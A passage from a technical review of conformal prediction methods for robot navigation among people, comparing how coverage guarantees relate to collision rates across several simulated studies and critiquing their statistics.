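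The cap also reintroduces the requirement that the new trajectory be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal warn that the filter itself can violate this requirement if its recovery actions don't appear in the recordings. This is the policy-dependent shift again, now in a method that adapts. They say that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

Cao and Bansal's filter performed better in tests than its theorem would suggest. In 480 runs, a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the filter had to step in before a bad throw. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the strongest competing filter. The theorem can't explain this, because its bound allows misses on half the steps. More likely, the filter did well because observed prediction error is a good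 warning sign. However, the replayed commands did not respond to what happened, and no people were moving around the arm.

### Controlling the loss instead of the coverage

Coverage matters to a planner only because it helps to prevent harm, so an engineer could try to control the harm directly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do this with a single setting θ for how boldly the planner behaves, such as how lightly it penalises paths near people. After each step, the robot observes its actual loss ℓ_t and updates

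θ_next = θ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. The robot needs no prediction sets, and it ignores forecast errors about people who are nowhere near its path. Under one condition, the average loss after t steps is at most

ε + ((θ_1 − θ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The condition is that the planner is "eventually safe", meaning that there is some setting θ_safe such that, if the robot stays at least that cautious for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the pedestrians do. Prediction sets always meet this condition, because a set can be expanded to the whole plane, but a robot in a crowd may not. Lekeufack and colleagues report that pedestrians sometimes ran into their comparison robot when it stood still because its sets had become too large. The method therefore avoids having to infer safety from coverage, but it assumes that a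 sufficiently cautious robot is safe, which is a large part of what the engineer wanted to prove.

The choice of loss also matters. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on one scene of recorded pedestrians and required the robot's average distance from the nearest person to be at least two metres.

| Planner | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average distance to nearest person | Closest approach |
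|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 1 | 1 | 4.1 m | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 3 | 3 | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m |
| Conformal decision theory, η = 50 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 m | 0.61 m |
| Conformal decision theory, η = 100 or more | 3 | 0 | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.12–1.27 m |

All five robots that collided kept well over the required average distance. Even the planner that ignored people met the target. The safe runs differed from the others in their step size, which was large enough for the robot to move away quickly when someone approached. The theorem doesn't specify how large that is. According to Lekeufack and colleagues, the adaptive sets failed because they sometimes grew too slowly for the robot to swerve and sometimes grew so large that it had to stop in people's way. The test used one scene, one starting point and one goal, so it can illustrate these failures but not measure how often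 they happen.

An engineer could choose a stricter loss that equals 1 whenever the robot is too close to someone and 0 otherwise. The average loss would then be the share of time the robot is unsafe, but all of that unsafe time could still fall in one encounter. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the same rule with control barrier functions. Its theorem also assumes eventual safety and bounds only the average loss.

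Averages of this kind also count a near miss and a serious collision equally unless the loss distinguishes them. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. In their version of adaptive conformal prediction, a miss that leads to a violation counts as 1 + b × cost. The cost is between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses the weight b. With b = 10, the worst violation enlarges the sets about as much as 11 ordinary misses. The long-run frequency of violations is at most α and their average cost is at most α/b, again assuming that the planner always has a feasible action.

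On a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill, this cut violations from 5.98% of steps to 1.53%, with α = 0.1 in both cases. But much of the gain may come from the method being stricter overall, since high-cost misses use up the allowance faster. Ordinary adaptive conformal prediction with α = 0.01 had violations on only 0.89% of steps, with a lower average cost and slightly better task performance. None of the four test problems included other agents.

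### A guarantee for each step

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) object that conformal decision theory controls a long-run average, while people near a robot care more about the next few seconds. They aim for a probability of safety at each step. Their method uses conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from bounding the probability of a miss to bounding the expected size of a loss. Here the loss is the amount by which the error in a barrier condition exceeds the robot's safety margin. Calibration keeps the expected loss below α + s, where s allows for the difference between the calibration data and the present situation.

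Gonzales and colleagues turn an expected loss into a probability with Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. If the robot adds (α + s)/γ to its margin, it satisfies the barrier condition at the next step with probability at least 1 − γ. With α = γ = 0.01, the addition is 1 + 100s in the units of the barrier condition, so a shift of s = 0.01 would double it from 1 to 2. They acknowledge that s is difficult to compute and expect it to be small when behaviour changes gradually. The method thus moves the robot's unknown effect on people from the coverage probability into s, which the engineer has to guess.

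Even a correct 99% guarantee for each step is weak over a whole episode. The head-on encounters between a robot and a pedestrian lasted 80 steps, so by the union bound, up to 80% of them could contain a violation.

The robot they tested also departs from the theorem, because a neural network chooses its margin from the current situation and the guarantee doesn't cover the network's mistakes. The model of human behaviour in their crowd tests comes from recordings without robots. In those tests, 3.0% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 38.8% for a barrier controller that ignored uncertainty, but the rate of safety violations was still 53.2%. Gonzales and colleagues say that the robot missed its 99% target because the network's margins were imperfect, and that a shift in behaviour during operation would make the method perform worse. In the head-on encounters, a robot with a fixed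 margin came much closer to the target, with violations in 1% of them and no collisions, but it reached its goal only 14% of the time.

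## Simulations that measure coverage and collisions together

Engineers can count coverage misses and collisions in the same simulated runs and check whether one predicts the other. The few teams that report both have found robots that rarely collided even though their coverage was far below target, and robots with nearly perfect coverage that sometimes failed to reach their goals.

### Recalibrating after each deployment

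Binny and Dixit compared one-time calibration with repeated recalibration in simulations of two, and then three, vehicles that start on a circle and drive to roughly opposite points. All the vehicles plan with MPC and steer around one another. The planner has a separate radius for each of the ten steps it looks ahead. To calibrate once, as Lindemann and colleagues do, Binny and Dixit recorded 1,000 runs in which no vehicle kept a margin, then left the resulting radii unchanged. For recalibration, they also recorded 1,000 runs, but in four rounds of 250, each driven with the latest radii.

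To keep a radius from swinging back and forth, they move it only part of the way towards its new value:

r_next = (1 − γ)r + γq,

where r is the current radius, q is the radius calculated from the newest runs, and γ lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example where the error was 3 − 1.2r metres, plain recalibration never settled. With γ = 0.8, the next radius is 2.4 − 0.76r, so its distance from the fixed point of 1.36 metres shrinks by about a quarter each round.

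Their convergence theorem leaves out the smoothing and requires L_MPC × L_CP < 1. L_MPC bounds how far the distribution of paths shifts when the radius changes by one metre, and L_CP bounds how much the calculated radius changes when that distribution shifts by one unit. If the product is below 1, every round brings the radius closer to a single fixed point.

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This looks optimistic, because they measure the shift by the average distance paths have to move, and a percentile can jump even when that average is small. Suppose 91% of errors are 0.5 metres and 9% are 2 metres, so the 90th percentile is 0.5 metres. If 2% of the paths change enough to raise their errors from 0.5 to 2 metres, paths move by 3 centimetres on average, but the 90th percentile rises by 1.5 metres. L_CP would then have to be at least 50. The theorem also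 assumes that the planner's behaviour changes smoothly with the radius, and the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues makes the same assumption when it uses L_U.

The results come from 200 test runs for each method. "Success" means that the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Test | Method | Missed | Collided | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | No margin | – | 43.00% | 57.0% |
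| | Calibrated once | 0.30% | 0.00% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 12.35% | 0.50% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.10% | 1.50% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | No margin | – | 35.17% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.40% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 11.03% | 1.00% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.10% | 0.00% | 97.0% |

In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used prediction sets. With one-time calibration, its radii were much too large, so it never collided but failed to arrive in 9.5% of runs. Binny and Dixit attribute these failures to deadlocks. The errors were probably larger in the calibration runs because the vehicles came close and both had to swerve. Once one vehicle kept its distance, the other could drive straighter, and its average deviation from its reference path fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Recalibration shrank the radii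 and raised the success rate. The collision counts for the three methods with a margin (none, one and three in 200 runs) are too close to rank the methods.

With three vehicles, all using prediction sets, the shift was in the opposite direction. Each vehicle made detours to keep its margins, which raised average deviations from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so the radii calculated from the earlier, straighter paths were too small. Misses reached four times the permitted rate. Even so, the collision rate was 2.33%, compared with 35.17% when the vehicles had no margin.

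The 40.40% miss rate probably overstates how often individual forecasts missed. Binny and Dixit define the miss rate as a share of prediction instances, but the rates they give for each look-ahead are whole multiples of 1/200 with two vehicles and of 1/600 with three. They therefore seem to have counted runs in which the largest error exceeded the radius, once per vehicle in the three-vehicle test. The average run lasted about 110 steps, and one bad forecast in a run would count as much as a hundred. The collision rate seems to use the same base, so 2.33% is 14 vehicles out of 600. Since every collision involves at least two vehicles, at most seven of the 200 runs can have contained one.

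The separate rounds show how much the radius matters. With two vehicles, the first recalibrated radii had a miss rate of 0.20% and caused no collisions. The second, smaller set had a miss rate of 16.60%, just above the permitted 15%, and 13 of the 200 runs (6.5%) ended in a collision. That increase is too large to be chance. With three vehicles and a retrained predictor, the first round had a miss rate of 71.25%, about four times as high, but a similar collision rate of 5.83%. By the third round, misses had fallen to 12.25% and collisions to zero. Fewer misses went with fewer collisions within the three-vehicle test, but the miss rate in one scene would not have helped predict collisions in the other.

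Binny and Dixit also report that recalibration did not settle with three vehicles when they left the predictor unchanged. It met their stopping rule after four rounds because the radii had changed little since the third. When they continued, the radii began to change again, with wider swings when there was less smoothing, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The second round was the best, with 9.78% misses and 89.5% success, but success fell to 81.0% in the third. Their safety guarantee applies to radii that recalibration leaves unchanged, so an engineer who relies on the stopping rule could deploy radii that are only temporarily close to meeting that condition. Sampling noise may explain part of the movement, since each round had only 250 runs.

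### Simulating the crowd's reaction to each plan

Recalibrating after deployment exposes people to the robot while its radius is still wrong. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead recalibrates in a simulator before the robot moves.

1. Make a plan with no margin.
2. Simulate several short episodes from the current positions, in which the robot follows that plan and the pedestrians, with randomly varied goals, react to it.
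3. Measure the predictor's errors in those episodes and calculate a radius for each step of the forecast.
4. Plan again with the new radii, and return to step 2 with the new plan.

After one to ten repetitions, the robot carries out either the first step of the plan, which lasts a quarter of a second, or the first five steps, and then starts again. A penalty on changes to the plan helps the repetitions converge.

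Suppose they do converge, so that the latest plan produces the same reactions as the one before, and the planner finds a feasible solution. The theorem of Huang and colleagues then states that the robot keeps clear of all N people for the next T steps with probability at least

1 − αNT,

where α is the permitted miscoverage for one person at one step. In their main test, α was 0.05, with ten people and five steps, so the bound is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5 = −1.5. A probability can't be negative, so the theorem promises nothing at these settings. It is empty even for their smallest crowd of five, where the bound is −0.25. A 95% guarantee with ten people would need α = 0.001 and therefore at least 999 calibration errors. The simulator can produce that many quickly, but Huang and colleagues take them from overlapping stretches of a few episodes and assume that they are exchangeable. Even then, the guarantee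 would cover only one plan, which lasts 1.25 seconds.

They counted a forecast for one person as covered only if all five positions fell within their radii. By the union bound, coverage should be at least 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75. The table shows results for ten people when the robot carried out one step at a time. The adaptive methods are two versions of the earlier planner by Dixit and colleagues. One responds to the average miss across the crowd, and the cautious one treats a miss for any person as a miss for everyone.

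| Method | Coverage | Success | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 0.82 | 1.00 | 11.25 s |
| Adaptive, average | 0.91 | 0.98 | 11.58 s |
| Adaptive, cautious | 0.96 | 0.96 | 12.95 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11.33 s |

The fixed radius had the lowest coverage and the highest success rate, while the cautious adaptive method had the highest coverage and the lowest success rate. But 100 runs per method are too few to show that better coverage made the robot less safe. The two methods differed by four successful runs, and a gap at least that large would appear about 12% of the time if they were equally good. If one method had no failures in 100 runs, another would need at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Huang and colleagues would have needed about 420 runs per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 99% success rate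 from a 96% one.

Coverage is an average over many forecasts in every run, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.96 is far too large to be chance. But the test did not detect a difference in success.

A run fails if the robot hits someone or doesn't reach the goal. The cautious method's regions sometimes forced long detours, so its four failures may not all have been collisions.

Huang and colleagues calibrated the fixed-radius method on crowds without a robot, as its engineer would have. Its lower coverage of 0.82 is evidence that pedestrians became harder to predict once the robot was among them. That coverage is still above the bound of 0.75, so this shift did not break the guarantee.

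Huang and colleagues tested their method on simulated pedestrians that used ORCA, the same steering rule as the pedestrians in the robot's internal simulator. The method would not have this advantage on a street. When the robot carried out five steps at a time, coverage was 0.93 whether it repeated the loop once, three times or ten times. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shared rule and expect real people to require more repetitions. But more repetitions would not help if the simulator is wrong about how people react, because the radii would converge to values that suit the simulated crowd.

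When the radii left no feasible plan, the robot reused its most recent feasible one. Huang and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses if this continues for more than the five forecast steps. The planner in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) clips its regions to make navigation easier, which gives up the nominal 90% coverage.

### Scoring the robot's own estimate of collision risk

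Some planners estimate the probability of a collision directly, and an engineer can compare that estimate with how often collisions occur. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) made this comparison in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*. Their planner draws 400 random control sequences, estimates the collision risk of each, and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those that score better. The risk estimate accounts for uncertainty about both the pedestrians' future positions and the robot's current position.

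At every time step, they compared the predicted probability p of a collision at the next step with the outcome c, which was 1 if a collision occurred and 0 if not. They used two standard scores. The Brier score is the average of (p − c)². Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability the planner assigned to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A collision predicted with 10% probability adds 2.3 to the sum, and one predicted with 0.1% probability adds 6.9. They counted a collision whenever the centres of the robot and pedestrian were less than 0.8 metres apart, so some very close passes counted as collisions.

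The simulated robot drove down a featureless 40-metre corridor, where it easily lost track of its own position. The pedestrians reacted to it as they would to any other object. Serfling and colleagues deliberately made each source of uncertainty either too small (overconfident) or too large (underconfident), with at least 100 runs per combination. These are the results for the most crowded scene:

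| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted risk per step | Steps with a collision | Log loss | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 1.04 | 87.7% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 1.16 | 47.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.13 | 95.4% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.20 | 67.3% |

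With overconfident inputs throughout, collisions were about 50 times as frequent as predicted. The planner's estimates were much worse than always predicting the average rate of 4.82%, which would have given a log loss of about 0.19.

The planner underestimated the risk in all four combinations, including those with inflated uncertainty, and in the two quieter scenes. It tends to favour control sequences whose risk it has underestimated, which may partly explain this. The limit was a 5% collision probability at each moment, and three of the four combinations stayed below it on average. A planner can therefore roughly meet its limit even when its risk estimates are wrong by a factor of 50.

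Overestimating the uncertainty about pedestrians slowed the robot, which took an average of 57 seconds to get through the corridor instead of 47, but it reached the goal more often. Serfling and colleagues regard this as the familiar freezing problem. Inflating both uncertainties, however, made the robot speed up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Its predicted risk halved, but it reached the goal in only 67.3% of runs.

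They attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose the forecast puts a pedestrian exactly where the robot is about to be. If the combined uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in each direction, the probability that she is within 0.8 metres of the robot is 86%. With a standard deviation of 4 metres, it falls to 2% because the probability is spread over a larger area. A planner with a 5% limit on collision probability would then drive straight at her predicted position because the forecast is so uncertain. Planners that keep out of prediction sets don't have this problem, since a larger set can only rule out more plans.

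Dilution may not be the whole explanation. To inflate the robot's uncertainty about its position, Serfling and colleagues raised the motion noise in its localisation software, which can also make the position estimate less accurate. When the uncertainty about pedestrians was too small, this change cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 87.7% to 47.3%. The robot getting lost would explain that drop better than dilution, because the predicted risk was already close to zero. The scores and collision rates are also averages over successful runs only, so they leave out more than half the runs that combined inflated position uncertainty with too little uncertainty about pedestrians.

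### An obstacle that ignores the robot

An obstacle that doesn't react makes it easier to isolate what the planner does with its prediction sets. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that moves cans while a virtual cylinder sweeps across its workspace. A neural network trained on demonstrations proposes eight short sequences of actions. The planner discards those that fail a safety check, which includes a margin for errors in forecasting the cylinder's motion, and carries out the most promising of the rest. If none passes, it corrects one of the proposals.

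They calibrated the margins for whole episodes with a joint score. One calibration is valid for any planner because the cylinder's motion doesn't depend on the arm. They then counted the episodes in which at least one forecast error exceeded its margin, both offline and in closed loop, with 200 episodes for each setting.

| Margin | Episodes with a miss, offline | Episodes with a miss, closed loop | Episodes with a collision |
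|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of episodes may miss | 50.5% | 40.0% | 0% |
| 20% of episodes may miss | 18.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 5% of episodes may miss | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1% of single forecasts may miss | 73.3% | 56.5% | 0% |

The closed-loop miss rates stayed at or below their targets, as the theorem requires. Most were lower than the offline rates, probably because the offline count includes every decision up to the time limit, while a closed-loop episode ends once the arm has delivered the can. In the bottom row, margins meant to cover 99% of single forecasts failed at some point in more than half the episodes.

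Collisions hardly depended on coverage. The arm never hit the cylinder, even when 40% of the episodes contained a coverage miss. A conventional safety filter, which corrects the network's first proposal instead of choosing among several, had one collision in 200 episodes at the loosest setting and none at the others. With no collisions in 200 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is far below the 40% of episodes with a miss.

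The sets in this test cover only the cylinder's position, not errors in the planner's prediction of the arm's own movement, which Moroncelli and Roveda did not calibrate. Their theorem therefore limits the probability of an unsafe episode to the permitted miss rate plus the probability that such an error uses up the remaining clearance. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, errors that large occurred in 12% of episodes, so the limit is about 17% rather than 5%.

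Moroncelli and Roveda had to enlarge the margins by only about 21% to reduce the share of episodes with a miss from half to 5%. So in most of the episodes with a miss, the cylinder went only slightly outside its region, and a little spare clearance was enough to make the miss harmless.

In a second test, a pedestrian crossed the path of a small wheeled robot without reacting to it. Planners with the same prediction sets had quite different contact rates, each measured over 1,500 runs. With margins calibrated to hold throughout 95% of episodes, the safety filter had contacts in 0.9% of runs and the planner that chooses among proposals in 0.7%. A version that also looks ahead, and prefers actions after which it is likely to find more safe ones, had none.

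When no proposal passed the check, the robot could fall back on a correction that might also fail the check, or brake along a path it had already checked. The theorem covers braking, but switching to it raised contacts to 2.0% for the filter and 1.3% for the planner without look-ahead. In all 50 of these contacts, the pedestrian walked into the robot after it had stopped, a case the guarantee excludes. Most real pedestrians would walk around a stationary robot, so the simulation probably overstates how often this would happen. Braking also raised the success rate of the planner without look-ahead from 60% to 81%.

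### Why coverage and collisions separate

A miss is dangerous only if the pedestrian ends up near the robot, and most directions take her elsewhere. In the earlier example, the robot stays at least 1.6 metres from the forecast position and must keep half a metre from the pedestrian. At that minimum distance, the half-metre circle around the robot spans about 36 of the 360 degrees around the forecast position. If errors were equally likely in every direction, at most one miss in ten would put her inside that circle, so with 10% miscoverage she would be too close at no more than 1% of moments. Real errors are not spread so evenly, and selection can make the dangerous directions more common.

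Replanning widens the gap, because many of the counted misses are in forecasts that the planner later replaces. In Binny and Dixit's round with 71.25% misses, forecasts ten steps ahead missed 94.33% of the time, but forecasts one step ahead missed only 32.83% of the time. When a forecast ten steps ahead is badly wrong, the vehicle usually still has time to correct its course.

The other agents' own efforts to avoid a collision may matter most. Huang and colleagues also tested a robot that used no prediction sets and steered by the same ORCA rule as the pedestrians. It succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, though it got in people's way for a larger share of the time than any robot that used prediction sets. A test in which everyone else steps aside can't show much about the value of coverage.

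Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues simulated a robot moving among recorded pedestrians, who couldn't step aside for it. The robot collided with them in 5% to 29% of runs, depending on the scene and the predictor. They trained four predictors on each of four scenes, once with the standard objective and once with an objective designed to make the predicted Gaussian ellipses more accurate. The new objective improved calibration in 15 of the 16 predictor-scene pairs. Among those 15, collisions fell in ten, rose in four and stayed the same in one, and the overall rate fell from roughly 16% to 13%. In one scene, outside a hotel, collisions rose for three of the four predictors. Each scene had only 44 to 108 runs, so many of these changes could be chance, but they are consistent with a modest benefit from better calibration.

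Lower coverage can also come with more collisions when obstacles can't move out of the way and the prediction error immediately affects the robot's own motion. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* tested teams of robots driving and flying in formation around fixed cylinders, with a conformal margin for errors in the robots' predicted acceleration. Without a correction for the shift that each new margin causes, coverage dropped below its 90% target and fewer robots completed their runs without a collision.

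To find out which of these causes is responsible, an engineer would have to record, for every collision, whether the other agent had left its region, by how much and in which direction. Moroncelli and Roveda come closest to this by tracing every contact to an unchecked correction, a braking manoeuvre or a stationary robot. Binny and Dixit's figures of 40.40% and 2.33% don't show how many collisions, if any, happened after an agent left its region.

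## Tests in crowds that differ from the calibration data

A crowd can also differ from the calibration data for reasons unrelated to the robot. Commuters walk faster than tourists, school groups stay close together, and a square that is half empty at ten may be packed at noon. These shifts are easier to study than the ones a planner causes, because an engineer can make one such change in a simulator and leave everything else alone. How much a test can reveal depends on how large the change was and whether anyone measured coverage afterward.

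### Faster walkers, groups and a different steering rule

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by reinforcement learning in one kind of simulated crowd and tested it in three others. Their planner is a neural network that outputs a velocity at each step. The prediction sets influence the network through its observations and its training, because there is no optimisation problem with constraints to tighten.

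For each pedestrian and each of five look-ahead steps, the system keeps a radius around the forecast position and adjusts it directly in metres. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.1, the radius grows by 9 centimetres if the pedestrian ends up outside it and shrinks by 1 centimetre otherwise. The system runs three versions of this update with different step sizes and favours whichever has recently fitted the forecast errors best. The network receives the radii along with the forecast positions, so it can learn to give more room to pedestrians who are hard to predict.

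During training, the system also draws circles around each pedestrian's current position and first two forecast positions. The circles around the forecasts include the adaptive radius. When the robot enters any circle, it receives a penalty proportional to its deepest intrusion at that step. Training maximises the reward for reaching the goal while holding the average total penalty per episode to a set limit. A multiplier on the penalty rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The limit applies only to the average over training episodes, so the trained network can still steer the robot into a circle.

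The training crowd had 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square. They avoided one another by the ORCA rule but ignored the robot. Yao and colleagues created unfamiliar crowds in three ways. They let one pedestrian in five walk at up to two metres per second (twice the robot's top speed), replaced ORCA with the social-force model, in which people repel one another, or made everyone walk in tight groups. They also trained two simpler networks, one that received the radii but had no cost limit and one that had neither. The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested in 1,250 episodes.

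| Crowd | Success, full method | Collisions, full method | Collisions, radii but no cost limit | Collisions, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96.93% | 2.93% | 5.92% | 7.33% |
| One in five walks fast | 87.17% | 12.75% | 23.04% | 25.81% |
| Social-force rule | 98.96% | 1.04% | 2.59% | 4.32% |
| Tight groups | 94.13% | 5.71% | 16.88% | 28.93% |

Success fell by 9.8 percentage points among fast walkers and by 2.8 among groups, but rose by two points when pedestrians followed the social-force rule. All the learned planners did better in the social-force crowd than in the ORCA crowd they had trained in. ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another, so social-force crowds are easier for the robot. An unfamiliar crowd is therefore not always harder, but fast walkers were hard for every planner. In the fast crowd, the full method's collision rate more than quadrupled,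 though it was still only half that of the network with neither addition.

The radii on their own helped a little in most crowds and a lot among groups, where results also varied widely between training runs. Adding the cost limit roughly halved the collision rate in the familiar and fast crowds and cut it further in the others. But the cost uses the radii, and Yao and colleagues didn't train a network with a cost limit and fixed-size circles. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the circles had to adapt, or whether any zone the robot learns to avoid would have worked as well.

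Some of the gain comes from the robot moving more cautiously. In the familiar crowd, the full method took 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 13.4 for the network that had the radii but no cost limit. When Yao and colleagues loosened the limit until the robot took 13.5 seconds, it collided in 5.68% of episodes, almost the same as the 5.92% without a limit. With travel times nearly equal, the constrained training barely reduced collisions in that crowd. It may have helped more in the unfamiliar crowds, but Yao and colleagues report no such comparison for those.

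Coverage was between 90.2% and 92.3% for the five look-aheads, close to the 90% target. Yao and colleagues don't break these figures down by crowd, so a reader can't tell whether coverage stayed near 90% among the fast walkers.

### Regions that follow the direction of the errors

If a pedestrian walks faster than the forecast, the error lies mostly along her path. A circle large enough to contain it reaches just as far to either side, where she is unlikely to be. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* replaces the circles with ellipses. For each pedestrian and look-ahead, the system averages the matrices eeᵀ, where e is a past error written as a vector, and rescales the result to a matrix S with determinant 1. S fixes the ellipse's direction and proportions, and an adaptive scale τ fixes its size. The region contains every position y for which

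(y − ŷ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − ŷ) ≤ τ²,

where ŷ is the forecast. Its area is πτ². An ellipse that reaches one metre along her path and 0.4 metres to either side covers 60% less ground than a circle with a one-metre radius.

The paper also changes the training so that the multiplier on the cost responds to the average over the worst 5% of episodes instead of the average over all of them. Otherwise, many safe episodes could offset a few very dangerous ones in the average.

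The tests used 20 pedestrians and included the method of Yao and colleagues. In the crossing flow, 11 or 12 pedestrians crossed the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 metres per second. In the merging flow, 10 to 14 converged on a narrow stretch of the route at 1.15 to 1.55 metres per second. In the third crowd, three-quarters of the pedestrians sped up from 0.8 to 1.8 times their usual pace, whereas training had included speeds only 20% above or below normal. Each rate comes from 1,250 episodes, and coverage is for forecasts one step (a quarter of a second) ahead.

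| Crowd | Collisions, Yao and colleagues | Collisions, circles with new training | Collisions, ellipses with new training | Coverage, circles | Coverage, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.72% | – | 2.24% | – | – |
| Crossing flow | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| Merging flow | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| Pedestrians speed up | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% | – | – |

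A robot using Yao and colleagues' method collided seven to eleven times as often in these crowds as in the familiar crowd. A robot that copes with some unfamiliar crowds can evidently still fail badly in others.

Average coverage was below the 90% target in both flows, and coverage at some points in the runs was lower still. In the crossing flow, the circles contained 88% of the true positions after 2.5 seconds, 52% after 10 seconds and 91% after 20 seconds. The ellipses contained 88%, 74% and 90% at the same times. The robot took 17 to 19 seconds to reach its goal, so coverage was probably lowest while it was among the crossing pedestrians. Most of the successful runs had ended by 20 seconds, so the higher coverage at that point reflects only the slower runs.

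The main cause of this dip is probably that the regions were still growing after the first misses, not the planner's one-metre cap on the radius. Even at 1.85 metres per second, a pedestrian covers less than half a metre in a quarter of a second.

In both flows the ellipses had better coverage and fewer collisions than the circles. They were also 60% smaller on average, which left the robot more room to manoeuvre, so better coverage may not explain the drop in collisions. Only in the crossing flow is the difference in collision rates, 25.5% against 21.4%, clearly larger than chance variation between episodes.

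### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

Adaptive regions grow only after a miss. Rahaman and colleagues aim to set the right radius from the start, which may be possible if the robot can observe what has changed. They assume that people's behaviour depends on a measurable condition, such as traffic density or visibility, and they generate new calibration data to match that condition.

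1. Record agents under several values of the condition and measure the predictor's errors.
2. Train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate forecast errors for any given value of the condition, time, look-ahead and agent.
3. During operation, measure the condition and generate several hundred synthetic episodes of errors.
4. Calculate the radii from these with a joint score, which takes the largest rescaled error in each episode.
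5. Enlarge the radii to allow for mistakes in the generated data.

The enlargement in the last step comes from robust conformal prediction. Suppose the generated scores can be paired with real ones so that the scores in each pair differ by at most ε. The real 90th percentile could then exceed the generated one by at most ε, so adding ε to the calibrated score is enough. If a share ρ of the real scores might have no such match, the engineer also raises the percentile by ρ. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the engineer would take roughly the 92nd percentile and add 0.1. In their tests, Rahaman and colleagues added only ε and did not raise the percentile.

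The engineer still has to know ε, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible without some prior knowledge. They estimate it either from a few real trajectories recorded under the same condition or from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error. For a condition that nobody has recorded, they use data from the most similar recorded conditions. The theoretical bound limits a root-mean-square distance, but the correction needs a limit on the largest distance, which the bound does not by itself provide. The method replaces the assumption that nothing has changed with an assumption about how wrong the generator can be. The new assumption is easier to defend for a condition close to the recorded ones than for a new kind of crowd.

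The test was a small ORCA simulation in which a car drove along a two-lane corridor, with one agent coming towards it in its own lane and another travelling in the other lane. The condition was the agents' average sideways speed, which the planner measured over a short initial period. Traffic density stayed the same, but the agents' speeds rose from a range of 0.5–1.0 to 0.55–1.05 metres per second, and their goals moved sideways across ten environments in steps of 0.03 metres. The generator trained on every second environment, so four of the other five lay between two training environments.

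Rahaman and colleagues measured coverage and safety over whole episodes, with a 90% target. With radii from the original calibration data, the open-loop planner often broke its safety constraint. With radii from synthetic data but no correction, it still sometimes did. With the correction, using either estimate of ε, coverage met the target in all ten environments and the planner almost never broke the constraint.

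Replanning removed much of this difference, and in closed loop even the planners with poor coverage had few collisions. Rahaman and colleagues also report that collisions happened only when an agent had moved well outside its prediction region, which supports the view that small misses are mostly harmless.

The corrected regions may be larger than necessary. The diffusion model generates each error separately, whereas real errors cluster in a few unusual walks. The largest of many independent errors tends to be bigger than the largest of many related ones, so a joint score computed from the synthetic errors overstates the radius, much as a union bound does. Planning with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples was also slow, taking up to half a second per step when each step in the simulation lasted an eighth of a second.

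### Denser crowds

*CoCoNav* tested a simulated robot as it crossed a ten-metre square with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards it, across its path or in random directions. The predictor was trained on footage of real pedestrians, so its training data included no simulated ones.

The planner forecasts 12 steps ahead and keeps a separate error bound for each step. In tests, the bound differed from the actual error by an average of about 0.02 metres at one step ahead and 0.46 metres at 12 steps. Each bound rises after a miss, as usual, but also includes a term that grows with the accumulated excess of misses and becomes infinite if that excess gets too large.

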